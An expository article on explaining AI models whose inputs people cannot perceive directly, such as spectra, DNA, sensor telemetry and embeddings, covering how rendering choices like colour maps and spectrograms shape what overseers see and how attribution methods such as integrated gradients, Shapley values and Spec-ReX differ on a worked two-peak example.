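# Explaining AI models whose inputs humans cannot perceive

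## What makes an input imperceptible, and what an overseer needs from an explanation

Many artificial intelligence (AI) models take in data that no person can see, hear or read directly, such as the light that scatters off a molecule, a stretch of DNA, the readings of several hundred factory sensors, or a list of numbers produced by another model. Chemists, doctors, biologists and engineers use these models to identify substances and to predict disease and machine failures. An overseer, who may be a plant operator, clinician, laboratory scientist or auditor, must still decide whether to accept the output. The overseer can examine the model's evidence only after a tool has converted it into a picture, sound, chart or sentence.

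A model here is a program that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers. Training automatically adjusts those numbers over many examples until the outputs fit the examples well. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so people ask for an explanation, which is an account of why the model gave the output it did. The most common kind is an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, software usually overlays the scores on the picture as a heat map.

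Suppose a model labels a photograph "dog" and a heat map highlights the animal's ears. The viewer can recognize the ears. If the map highlights the lawn instead, the viewer can recognize that too, and may worry about how the model will label a dog on a beach. But if the input is a DNA sequence and the map highlights letters 212 to 220, the viewer has no idea what those letters do. In *Position*, a paper about genomic models, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) ran five attribution methods on one model and one sequence from a data set on CTCF, a protein that binds to particular sites on the genome. One method put nearly all the score on a single sharp peak, another picked out a few isolated peaks, and a third spread the score noisily over the whole sequence. A viewer can't tell from the letters which map to trust. Yet when Zhou, Huang and Li surveyed 3,575 papers on genomics, they found that nearly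 half had checked their explanations by visual inspection.

A person who knows the domain can look at an explanation and judge its plausibility, which is the degree to which it looks right to them. Looking can't establish its faithfulness, which *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. With the dog, for example, the explanation could highlight the ears when the model in fact used the lawn. With the DNA, the viewer needs an outside source, such as a database of known binding sites, even to judge plausibility.

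### Four kinds of input

A Raman spectrometer shines a laser on a sample and measures how strongly the sample scatters light at each of many frequency shifts, which chemists express in wavenumbers. The result is a long list of intensities, such as 0.42 at wavenumber 1,001, 0.67 at 1,002 and 0.81 at 1,003 (made-up values). Contreras and Bocklitz (2024), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for spectroscopy data*, treat the intensity at each wavenumber as one input feature, so a single spectrum can easily have a thousand features. A model takes the whole list and returns, for example, a subtype of breast cancer.

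Many models receive DNA as a sequence of four-number vectors, one for each letter: A is (1,0,0,0), C is (0,1,0,0), G is (0,0,1,0) and T is (0,0,0,1). The fragment GATA becomes (0,0,1,0), (1,0,0,0), (0,0,0,1), (1,0,0,0). From a few hundred or a few thousand of these vectors, a model might predict whether a certain protein will attach to the DNA and turn a gene up or down. A person can read "GATA" aloud but perceives only the spelling. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, notes that both the inputs and the internal representations of genomic models are harder to interpret than those of text models.

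Telemetry is the stream of readings that machines send out. One row might hold a time, a bearing temperature of 88 °C, a pressure of 3.1 bar, a vibration of 0.7 mm per second and two hundred more columns, and the next row arrives a second later. Any one column is easy to read as a line plot, but a model can base a failure warning on how forty columns move together, which is hard to see from separate plots.

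An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an item. It is the least perceptible of the four because its numbers are not direct measurements of anything in the world. For example, Patlatzoglou and colleagues started with the electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's voltage with 4,096 values on each of eight channels. They averaged the heartbeats into one typical beat and trained a network to compress that beat into 80 numbers, from which it could rebuild the beat almost exactly. A second model used only those 80 numbers to predict the patient's age, sex and risk of death within five years.

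### Three conditions that people run together

"Humans can't see what the model sees" can mean at least three things. The input may be imperceptible, so that nobody can take it in without converting it first. The input may be in plain view, but the pattern the model uses is invisible. Or a person may be able to perceive both but have no concept that fits the pattern. These problems need different remedies. A good chart can make an imperceptible input visible, but it doesn't reveal an invisible pattern, which somebody has to find and point out. If the person lacks the concept, pointing out the pattern doesn't help either, because they still can't make sense of it.

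An ECG's input is, strictly speaking, imperceptible, since nobody senses millivolts on the skin, but the line plot is so old and standard that a trained cardiologist can read it. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the cardiologist sees a sequence of named waves (P for the activation of the upper chambers, QRS for the sharp spike of the lower ones, and T for their recovery) and diagnoses an enlarged left ventricle chiefly from the height of the QRS. None of the three conditions holds for that diagnosis, and the cardiologist can check a heat map much as the dog's viewer can.

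The results are different when the model predicts the patient's sex. Patlatzoglou and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen woman's recording as more female than a randomly chosen man's; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard network with the full recording reached 0.94, while their most explainable model, built on the 80 features, reached 0.81. The explainable model was also a weaker learner, so the gap doesn't show how much of the pattern people cannot see. A cleaner comparison uses the same type of network, which scored 0.93 when trained on the original averaged beats and 0.90 when trained on the rebuilt beats. The rebuilt beats differed from the originals by 0.006 millivolts on average, which on standard ECG paper is about six hundredths of a millimetre, thinner than the pen line. So some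 of the accuracy comes from detail that is mostly too fine to see on the page, and Patlatzoglou and colleagues warn that this detail may include faint muscle activity unrelated to the heart.

The retina is a clear case of an invisible pattern, because the input is an ordinary colour photograph. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of healthy retinas, one male and one female, and asked them to pick the male. They were right 51.6 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. The team had also trained a network on the same task. They studied its heat maps, along with photographs that software had altered to shift the network's prediction towards male or female, and proposed 14 measurable differences between the sexes. Nine held up on 100 new images, and five of those held up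 on another 400, including a longer and more branched network of blood vessels in men and a darker ring around the optic disc. After about 15 minutes of teaching, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 per cent. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did just as well.

An invisible pattern can become visible once somebody describes it, but the description may be only partial. Accuracy at picking the male from a pair is equivalent to an AUC, so the ophthalmologists had roughly caught up with the network their lesson was based on, which scored 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets. But Delavari and colleagues also cite an earlier model, trained on nearly 1.8 million images, that reached 0.97. Most of the difference between 0.66 and 0.97 has no agreed description, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study of residents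 of the Japanese island of Kumejima, still calls the responsible features elusive, despite heat maps.

More heat maps may not reveal which feature a model uses. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on eyes damaged by diabetes, after matching men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar. Its two networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The maps highlighted the macula, at the centre of the retina, in women's eyes, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men's. The paper draws only a hypothesis from this, because the maps mark the regions that matter without identifying the feature or lesion inside them.

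A chemist with a spectrum is somewhere in between. The line plot makes the input readable, and the peaks have physical meanings. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026) describes a method that scores whole zones of a spectrum that an expert has marked out beforehand. In a study of soil fertility, its top zones belonged to calcium, manganese, silicon and iron, and a soil chemist can ask whether those elements ought to matter. Biological samples are harder to interpret. *Machine Learning for Biomedical Raman Spectroscopy* (2026) points out that an attribution can find the region that separates sick from healthy tissue without identifying the molecular mechanism, and that the region itself may change with how the laboratory cleaned up the data. Proteins, fats and nucleic acids can all contribute to the same region. Mass spectra of mixed microbes pose a similar problem. According to *Revisiting Explainable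 AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), standard attribution picks out isolated bins or broad peaks, but a microbiologist wants to know which species are in the mixture. The chemist's difficulty is that too many concepts fit, which does not quite match any of the three conditions.

The Kumejima study makes the usual comparison between a concept that humans really lack and board games. Everyone can see the board and the move, but experts still cannot explain why the program chose it. Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, calls the gap between a model's scientific success and human understanding the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". The name reverses the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Boge's example is AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2020, a staff member of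 Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly improving anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to shape. Still, it is hard to establish that no human concept fits, and safer to say that nobody has found one yet. Before 2023, someone could have said that no human concept explained how models tell a person's sex from a retinal image, but part of the answer turned out to be a dark ring and some extra branches.

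### How the computation runs and what its variables mean

The model's internal workings add to the difficulties posed by the data and its patterns. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity in *Position*, an argument about models of data that change over time. Structural opacity concerns how the computation runs, and semantic opacity concerns what its variables mean to the people who use it.

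Their example is an engineer who watches a machine through its temperature. If the critical temperature is 90 °C and four successive readings are 88, 93, 96 and 91, the engineer sees overheating in the last three. The engineer might add up the excess, 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, as a rough measure of thermal stress, the cumulative exposure that wears parts out. In the model, one component encodes the readings as a list of numbers, another uses that list to update a second list, called the hidden state, and a third turns the hidden state into a failure warning. After those four readings the hidden state might be (0.12, −0.83, 0.40, …), and no entry in it has to correspond to overheating, stress or anything else the engineer has a word for.

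Full access to the model's internals would not fix this. If the update were just multiplication by a fixed table of numbers, *z*ₜ₊₁ = **A***z*ₜ, an engineer could follow every step and still not know what *z* stands for. Conversely, a model could hold temperature, thermal stress and degradation as separate labelled quantities, as concept-based models try to do, but connect them through a network so complex that the engineer can read each value without being able to tell how one affected another. De Felice and colleagues set a strict standard for the labels, requiring the model's variable to equal the engineer's concept with probability one at every moment, given the readings so far. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect a model to meet that standard.

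The distinction draws on Facchini and Termine's work. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* argues that opacity depends on who is asking and for what purpose. A computer scientist finds a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) transparent and a deep network opaque. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find both equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism. The paper also notes that the steps that prepare data for a network often make it unrecognizable and usually cannot be reversed. This matters for embeddings, because a simple weighted sum of 80 numbers, though a very transparent model, explains very little to a person who does not know what the numbers represent.

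Semantic opacity is also easy to mistake for a missing concept, one that no person has and that therefore has no label. The engineer already has the concept of thermal stress, so if the model's internal numbers contain an equivalent, somebody can in principle find and label it.

### What the overseer wants to know

An overseer usually has to decide what to do with a single output. It would help to know which evidence the model used, whether that is the right kind of evidence, whether the case is unusual, and when to override the model.

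Attribution addresses which evidence a model used, but often in units people can't interpret. Menadjiev and colleagues give the example of a map showing that "sample 137 was important" in a heartbeat. Two samples in one beat can have the same voltage but belong to different waves, so neither the voltage nor the position means much until someone matches the sample to the P wave, QRS complex or T wave.

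Overseers need their own knowledge to judge whether the evidence is of the right kind, and they can apply it only if the translation has worked. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review of the field, says that physicians may hesitate to act when they cannot tell whether a model relies on physiology or on an artefact of the recording. The review adds that this matters most for conditions that doctors do not traditionally diagnose from an ECG, such as high potassium or a weakly pumping heart. Cardiologists also know the least about what the right evidence would look like for these conditions.

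Judging whether a case is unusual requires comparing it with the cases in the training data, and an explanation of a single output rarely includes that comparison. A heat map for a patient unlike any in the training data can look as crisp as one for a routine patient. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, treats this judgement as a clinical skill, that of knowing when an output warrants confidence and when it calls for caution.

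Finally, an overseer needs evidence to override a model, whatever power the law gives them. A cardiologist who doubts a model's account of a heart rhythm can reread the trace. One who doubts its estimate of potassium has to order a blood test, because rereading the trace won't provide the answer. In genomics the nearest equivalent to the blood test is a laboratory experiment, and 2.81 per cent of the studies that Zhou and colleagues surveyed had run one to check what their explanations implied.

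## Rendering: turning signals into pictures and sounds

A rendering converts data into something people can see or hear, such as the cardiologist's trace or the chemist's plot of a spectrum. The same data with the same settings always give the same result. But somebody has to choose the settings, and that choice can make a feature obvious or invisible.

People use the same drawing tools to render a model's input data and to render explanations, which are scores that a separate program has calculated about the model. A heat map laid over an ECG shows both. The black line is the input, and the colours are attribution scores, which can be wrong even when the line is accurate. Other drawings leave out the input. For example, Contreras and Bocklitz include the waterfall plot in their list of plots that researchers use to explain models of spectra. It starts from a base value and adds each feature's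 contribution in turn until it reaches the prediction, showing these contributions as a row of bars without the spectrum itself.

The model itself usually works on the unrendered data. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, describe a Google DeepMind model that takes in one million letters of DNA at a time, enough to fill 250 pages at 4,000 letters per page. Exceptions include the many sound-recognition networks that take a picture of the sound as input. But the overseer's picture generally holds less information than the model's input, and a detail lost in rendering can still affect the output. One example is the ECG detail, thinner than a pen line, that helped a network predict a patient's sex.

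### Signals that change over time

The simplest rendering of telemetry is a line plot, with time on the horizontal axis and the reading on the vertical axis. For the bearing whose temperature went 88, 93, 96, 91 °C, the rise of 8 degrees takes up 4 per cent of the height on an axis from 0 to 200 °C, and the line looks flat. On an axis from 85 to 100 °C, the same rise takes up more than half the height and looks alarming.

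Smoothing replaces each reading with the average of the readings around it. This removes jitter but also short events. If the temperature jumps by 30 degrees for one second, a 60-second average rises by only half a degree. Even without deliberate smoothing, showing a whole day on a screen 2,000 pixels wide means fitting about 43 one-second readings into each column of pixels. Drawing their average hides the spikes, while drawing the highest and lowest readings keeps the spikes but hides how long they lasted.

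Signals with many channels are also hard to display. Two hundred plots stacked on a screen 1,000 pixels tall get five pixels each, and two hundred lines on one set of axes overlap too much to read. Most engineers would pick ten channels and ignore the others, even though the model may be using them.

A vibration sensor can take thousands of readings a second, too many for a line plot to show individually over any useful length of time, so engineers often draw a spectrogram instead. The software cuts the signal into short, usually overlapping windows and calculates the strength of each frequency in each one. It draws each window as a thin vertical strip, with low frequencies at the bottom, high ones at the top, and colour showing strength. The strips are placed side by side to show how the frequencies change over time.

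The window length is hard to choose. A window lasting *T* seconds can separate two frequencies only if they differ by at least roughly 1/*T* hertz (cycles per second). Suppose a worn machine hums at both 50 and 53 hertz and also clicks every 0.05 seconds. To separate the hums, the engineer needs windows of at least a third of a second, but each would contain at least six clicks, which would blur together. A window of 0.02 seconds separates the clicks but can't distinguish frequencies less than about 50 hertz apart, so the hums merge. The engineer can draw both spectrograms, but no single window length separates both the hums and the clicks.

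An ordinary spectrogram also leaves out the phase, i.e. where each wave is in its cycle when the window begins, so a signal and its upside-down copy have identical spectrograms. For an ECG that could be a serious loss, because an upside-down trace can mean somebody swapped the electrodes. A model that takes the raw voltages has access to the difference.

Sonification converts data into sound, most often by mapping values to pitch, loudness or rhythm. A Geiger counter, for example, uses the rhythm of its clicks. To turn the bearing's temperature into pitch, an engineer could assign 220 hertz to 80 °C and double the frequency for every 10 degrees. The four readings then become notes of about 383, 542, 667 and 472 hertz, so a listener hears two steps up and one down. With doubling, every degree sounds like the same size of step, because people judge pitch by ratios. If the engineer instead added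 a fixed number of hertz per degree, one degree would sound like a bigger step on a cool bearing than on a hot one. The engineer also chooses the playback speed. A day of one-second readings, played at a hundred a second, lasts over 14 minutes, and a listener can't glance back at earlier readings as someone viewing a chart can.

Sound can reach people whose eyes are busy. Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards sonification in multimodal and user-friendly explainable artificial intelligence*, propose it for surgeons, drivers and people with impaired sight. They suggest sonifying the explanation as well as the input, for instance by separating a recording into its sources and playing only those that drove the decision. They also claim that people take in large amounts of information better by ear than by eye, but they ran no experiment to test this. Among the risks, they note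 that no benchmark exists for comparing a sonified explanation with a visual one. Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence best supports using sound as an alarm or a supplement.

### Squeezing data into colours

A hyperspectral camera measures how much light arrives from each point of a scene in perhaps 200 narrow bands, many of them outside human vision. A screen has only three colours to show them with, so an analyst makes a false-colour image by picking three bands, stretching each to fill the screen's brightness range, and assigning them to red, green and blue. With 200 bands, there are nearly eight million ways to choose and assign the three. Analysts can also mix all the bands into three weighted sums, but this still reduces 200 numbers to three at each point. Two leaves with the same values in the three chosen bands will look identical, even if they differ sharply in a fourth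 band that the model relies on.

The colour assigned to each band also affects how easily people notice it. According to *Ten simple rules to colorize biological data visualization*, blue and yellow can both have 100 per cent brightness in a common computer colour system, yet the blue looks much darker. A band shown in blue is therefore easy to overlook.

Many renderings show one number at each point, such as an attribution score or the strength of a frequency, using a colour map that assigns a colour to every value. Researchers have argued for years about the traditional rainbow map, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. In one experiment, 21 medical students searched drawings of arteries for regions where blood flow puts unusually low stress on the wall, a warning sign of heart disease. Students who had a scale from red to black found about 47 per cent more of these regions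 on flat drawings than those who had the rainbow, and about 82 per cent more on three-dimensional drawings. Yet in interviews before the experiment, all but one of the people who compared eight scales had liked the rainbow best, partly because they were used to it.

In *Rainbow Colormaps*, Reda compares this result with others in which the rainbow did best, and suggests that different colour maps bring out different features of the same data. To test this, Reda showed 70 people recruited online six images at a time and asked which one didn't belong. Four images were samples of the same pattern, a fifth had a different overall layout, and the sixth differed only in some small bean-shaped ripples. Reda had used earlier trials to make the two odd images about equally easy to spot. With the rainbow, people overwhelmingly picked the image with the different layout. With shades of a single blue,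 they picked the two about equally often, although they found fewer odd images overall.

Reda's explanation is that viewers divide the rainbow into about six named colours. This helps them trace large regions but makes small differences within one colour hard to see. A rainbow heat map is therefore a poor tool for an overseer searching for a short, faint feature. In a further experiment, people did better when they could switch between two colour maps, an option that takes almost no effort to provide.

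The data also affect which colour map works. Duan, Lin and colleagues, in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), measure how quickly the colour changes as the eye moves across a picture. This is the product of two rates:

colour change per unit of distance = (colour change per unit of value) × (value change per unit of distance)

The first rate depends on the colour map and the second on the data. When most values fall in a narrow range, they use only a small part of the colour map. For ocean temperatures, which are bunched in this way, the ranking of colour maps differed substantially from the ranking without data. Attribution scores can be bunched too. If one peak in a DNA sequence scores 1.0 and everything else scores below 0.05, everything else falls in the bottom twentieth of the colour map and will look like blank background, even if it contains a second motif.

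Even a well-designed grey scale can fail. *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (2026) scores a picture by how well a program can rebuild the data from it. One test used a landscape coloured by height and shaded to suggest relief. The program did best when it matched colours by hue alone, but grey has no hue, so the grey scale was useless with that method. A blue-to-red map failed only at its reddest end. *True colours or red herrings?*, a study of stress maps of fossil animals, also found that no colour map did well throughout, though it concluded that the rainbow was poorly suited to the job.

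Christen, Brugger and Fabrikant (2021), in *Susceptibility of domain experts to color manipulation indicate a need for design*, found that the colours of a brain scan swayed brain-imaging specialists more than lay people. They compared 134 brain-imaging specialists, 134 map specialists and 134 members of the public. Each person saw brain scans in one of four colour scales and rated, out of eight, how far they trusted a scan to support the statement that the brain was healthy, or dead. The brain-imaging specialists gave an average of 6.17 when the scans were in rainbow colours and between 4.76 and 5.15 with the other scales. Lay people's answers barely depended on the scale. Habit is a plausible cause, since the rainbow is close to standard for this kind of scan. However, the effect did not grow with experience, which counts against that explanation. The map specialists rated the rainbow the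 least suitable scale for their own field, but trusted it more than those ratings would predict.

Rainbow colour maps can still be useful. Ware, Stone and Szafir (2024), in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*, suggest placing particular hues at key values, as a sort of ruler. For example, an engineer could make the colour change at the critical 90 °C. This requires a deliberate choice, but *The misuse of colour in science communication* finds that scientists often choose passively. It also estimates that 8 per cent of men and 0.5 per cent of women have a colour-vision deficiency, and many of them cannot read a scale that mixes red and green of similar lightness.

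### Drawing DNA

Biologists usually draw the DNA pattern that a protein binds to, called a motif, as a sequence logo. They line up many known binding sites and count how often each letter occurs at each position. Each position becomes a column of stacked letters. The column's height shows how much the sites agree there, and each letter's height is proportional to its frequency.

The measure of disagreement is the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the frequency of each letter. *H* ranges from 0, when only one letter occurs, to 2 bits, when all four are equally common. The column's height is 2 − *H*. Suppose A has frequency 0.7 at some position, and C, G and T have 0.1 each. Then A contributes 0.36 to the entropy and the others 0.33 each, for a total of about 1.36 bits. The column is 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits high. The A takes up 0.7 of that, or 0.45 bits, and each of the other letters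 takes up about 0.06.

Each column is calculated separately, so the logo discards any dependence between positions. If half of one protein's sites read AT and half read TA, both columns show A and T at equal height. Another protein whose sites read AA, AT, TA and TT equally often has the same logo, although AA never occurs among the first protein's sites. A network can learn the rule "one A and one T", but someone checking it against the logo could not tell that it had.

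Software also draws attribution scores as rows of letters, which are easy to mistake for logos. A logo summarizes a collection of DNA, so a tall A means that most known sites have an A at that position. In an attribution drawing, which describes the model, a tall A means that this particular A contributed a lot to the prediction being explained.

Attribution drawings have a further problem when the model predicts a whole profile, such as how many DNA fragments an experiment will record at each position. The usual methods sum each input letter's effects across the profile into a single score. If a letter lowers the profile by 4 in the middle and raises it by 2 on either side (made-up numbers), its score can be zero. PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), a method from Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory at the Stowers Institute, avoids this by giving a separate score to every pair of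 input letter and output position. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*.

PISA draws these scores as a heat map or a squid plot. The heat map has a column for each input letter and a row for each output position, with red where the letter raises the prediction and blue where it lowers it. A letter with a long reach makes a vertical stripe, while one that affects only nearby positions makes a spot near the diagonal. The squid plot draws coloured lines from the input letters to the positions they affect and omits scores below a threshold. It is easier to take in, but the lines soon overlap, which made the plot hard to interpret for a stretch of fruit-fly DNA that helps to control a gene. The heat map of the same scores clearly showed three motifs for a protein called Zelda,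 the middle one with a reach of about 800 letters.

That heat map also showed a repeat of the letters C and A that was not visible in the summed scores. The model predicted that the repeat made the DNA less accessible at its centre and more accessible on both sides. When McAnany and colleagues simulated mutations in 712 such repeats, the central dip and the rises on either side flattened, but the total count hardly changed.

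PISA also exposed experimental bias. The fruit-fly model had learned from an experiment called ATAC-seq, in which an enzyme cuts DNA wherever it is open. The enzyme cuts some letter sequences more readily than others, so a model trained on the cuts learns this bias along with the biology. In the heat map, the bias formed a strong diagonal band that overshadowed the faint stripes of the Zelda motifs. Local biological effects can also produce a diagonal band, so the band alone didn't prove bias. In mouse stem cells, for example, the motif for the protein Nanog affects Nanog's binding only over a short range. But the team had also trained a model on closed DNA, which shows the enzyme's bias and little else. Its heat map contained only the band, and after the team removed what that model had learned, only the stripes remained.

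A second experiment, MNase-seq, was harder to correct. It locates nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around, by digesting the DNA between them and recording where the surviving fragments begin and end. Here the team had no model of the enzyme alone, so they built one out of PISA scores. A letter that helps to position a spool should affect both ends of the fragment equally. A letter that only affects where the enzyme cuts should matter at the nearby end. So for a letter near the left end:

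score for left end − score for right end = (biology + bias) − biology = bias

If the two scores were 0.9 and 0.2, for example, the bias would be 0.7. The team added up these differences to make an artificial record of the bias, trained a model on it, and removed what that model had learned. The band disappeared, and a known spool-positioning motif became visible in what had been noise. Two existing corrections removed less of the bias. The equation is approximate, because a partly unwrapped spool can shift at one end only, but restricting the calculation to spools of uniform size made no difference to the bias model's performance.

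PISA renders an explanation, and it adds less to the underlying method than the results might suggest. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the paper, a reviewer points out that PISA simply shows the unsummed scores of an existing attribution method. McAnany and colleagues agreed that the computation was trivial and said the novelty lay in the idea and its uses. The reviewer also thought the manuscript often relied on visual intuition, so the team checked some of the patterns on hundreds of further motifs. They also accept that a PISA plot shows the rules a model has learned, but not which proteins or mechanisms in the cell produce them.

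### Whether looking at a rendering counts as seeing

Philosophers were arguing about images of invisible things long before these models existed. Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) counts something as observable only if a person in the right place could perceive it unaided. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could go and look at them. A charged particle in a cloud chamber is unobservable because a person could see only the track it leaves, wherever they stood. Van Fraassen holds that we can accept a theory because it gets the observable facts right, without believing what it says about the rest.

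This suggests that a model's overseer should treat a rendering as another output. A bearing is observable, so an engineer who doubts a temperature plot can check the bearing with a thermometer. Nobody can directly observe the binding site shown in a DNA heat map. On van Fraassen's view, a biologist could rely on the model because its predictions match the laboratory's readings, and stay neutral on whether the highlighted letters do what the picture suggests.

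Ian Hacking replied, in *Do We See Through a Microscope?* (1981), that people learn to see with a microscope by doing things with it, such as injecting fluid into a cell and watching the cell change. He also pointed to small dots in blood platelets that appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. Since the two rely on different physics, it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false dots. Hacking also described a grid of labelled squares that a technician draws by hand, shrinks photographically and makes out of metal. Under a microscope, the tiny grid shows the same labels. Van Fraassen objected that this assumes the shrinking worked, which nobody can confirm with the naked eye.

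Overseers could meet Hacking's standard more easily, but not just by looking. They would need to change the data and check that the picture changes as it should. A known pattern deliberately added to the data would serve the same purpose as the metal grid. Agreement between pictures counts as evidence only if they come from independent sources. A squid plot and a heat map of the same PISA scores will always agree, even where the scores are wrong.

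Paul Humphreys, in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), rejects a fixed boundary around the unaided senses. Instruments can extend a sense we have, as a telescope does, or convert one sense into another, as when sonar appears on a screen. They can also detect properties that we have no sense for, such as magnetic spin. Humphreys discusses a natural way to justify trusting an instrument, which is to test it where its range overlaps with ordinary perception and then extend that trust step by step. Some renderings can be tested this way. An analyst can make a false-colour image from visible bands, compare it with the scene itself, and then move to infrared. An engineer can sonify a vibration that is already audible before trying one that isn't. The 80 numbers that represent a heartbeat can't be tested this way, because nobody has ever perceived any of them directly. An overseer can still change one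 of the numbers, rebuild the heartbeat and see how the trace changes.

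## Attribution: which parts of the input the model used

Most attribution methods change the input, or calculate what a change would do, and record the effect on the output. Their results differ mainly because they make different changes and divide credit differently when two parts of the input provide the same information.

Suppose a classifier reads a spectrum and outputs 1, for "present", if the spectrum contains peak A, peak B or both, and 0 otherwise. A technician runs a sample that has both peaks, gets a 1, and wants to know how much each peak contributed to that output.

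The most direct method is masking, in which software replaces one part of the input with a neutral value, called a baseline, and runs the model again. The part's score is the drop in the output. If the software replaces peak A with flat background, the output stays at 1 because peak B is still there, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason, and a reader who took these scores at face value would conclude that neither peak mattered.

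A gradient is the rate at which the output would change if one input number rose slightly, and a plot of these gradients is a saliency map. In the example, let *a* and *b* be the heights of the two peaks, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full height), and let the output be *a* + *b* − *ab*. The gradient is 1 − *b* with respect to *a* and 1 − *a* with respect to *b*, so when both peaks are at full height, this method also gives each a score of 0. Small changes to the input hardly affect the output when the model's confidence is already very high.

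Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), get around this by starting from a baseline and moving to the real input in a straight line, adding up the slopes on the way:

score of part *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input, *x*′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. If both peaks grow together from nothing, the slope for peak A falls steadily from 1 to 0. Its average is 0.5, so each peak scores 0.5. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, which is 1 here.

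Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The software adds the parts of the input to the baseline one at a time and records how much the output changes as each one arrives. It then averages over every possible order. If A arrives before B, A raises the output from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B arrives first, B gets the credit. Each peak therefore averages 0.5. The general formula is:

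φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

There are *d* parts, and the sum runs over every set S of parts that excludes *i*. *v*(S) is the output when only the parts in S keep their original values. The factorial fraction is the probability that a random order puts exactly the parts in S ahead of *i*. For peak A, S can be empty or contain only B, each with probability ½, so the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

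An input with *d* parts has 2ᵈ sets of parts to try, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 parts. SHAP, a popular family of programs, therefore estimates Shapley values by sampling or from gradients. LIME, another popular program, masks random sets of parts, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, and uses the weights as the scores.

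Spec-ReX calculates the causal responsibility of each part of a spectrum (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2026, *Causal responsibility based explainable AI for vibrational spectroscopy*). It cuts the spectrum into segments and masks them in different combinations. A segment's score is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other segments that must also keep their original values for the prediction to stay the same. Peak A alone keeps the prediction at "present", so *k* = 0 and the score is 1. Peak B also scores 1. If a prediction needed four segments together, each would have *k* = 3 and score 0.25. Spec-ReX then cuts the segments that scored above zero into smaller ones and repeats the process.

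Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) uses the same formula but defines *k* differently, as the number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters must switch sides before any single vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. By that definition, peaks A and B would score 1/2 each, because one would have to be removed before the other mattered.

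The differences are clearer when we compare the first classifier with a second one that outputs 1 only when both peaks are present. Sarpong and Commey work through this case for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

| Classifier's rule | Masking one peak | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Spec-ReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either peak is enough | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both peaks are necessary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

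All these scores are correct, because they measure different things. Masking one peak shows whether the prediction depends on it when everything else stays in place. Shapley values divide the credit for the prediction among the peaks, and Spec-ReX measures how close a peak comes to being enough on its own. If the technician suspects that peak A is contamination, masking is the most useful, since a score of 0 means the prediction would be the same without it. The Shapley value would not help, because it is 0.5 under both rules.

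Grad-CAM has no column in the table because its scores depend on the network's internals. It works only on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors along the input. In the last convolutional layer, each detector produces a row of numbers showing where it responded. Grad-CAM weights each row by the average gradient of the output with respect to that row, adds up the rows, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the length of the input. If the layer has 50 positions for a spectrum of 1,000 points, each position covers 20 points, and two narrow peaks close together can merge into one hump. Two networks that follow the same either-peak rule can also get different Grad-CAM maps if they use different detectors.

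### Nothing plays the part of a blank

Masking, integrated gradients, Shapley values and Spec-ReX all need a baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture. Someone looking at a photograph with a black patch can see that something is missing, but spectra, DNA and telemetry rarely have a baseline that people can recognize in this way. The choice of baseline can change the scores completely. If the baseline in the two-peak example already contained peak A, the output would be 1 from the start, and both peaks would get a Shapley value of 0.

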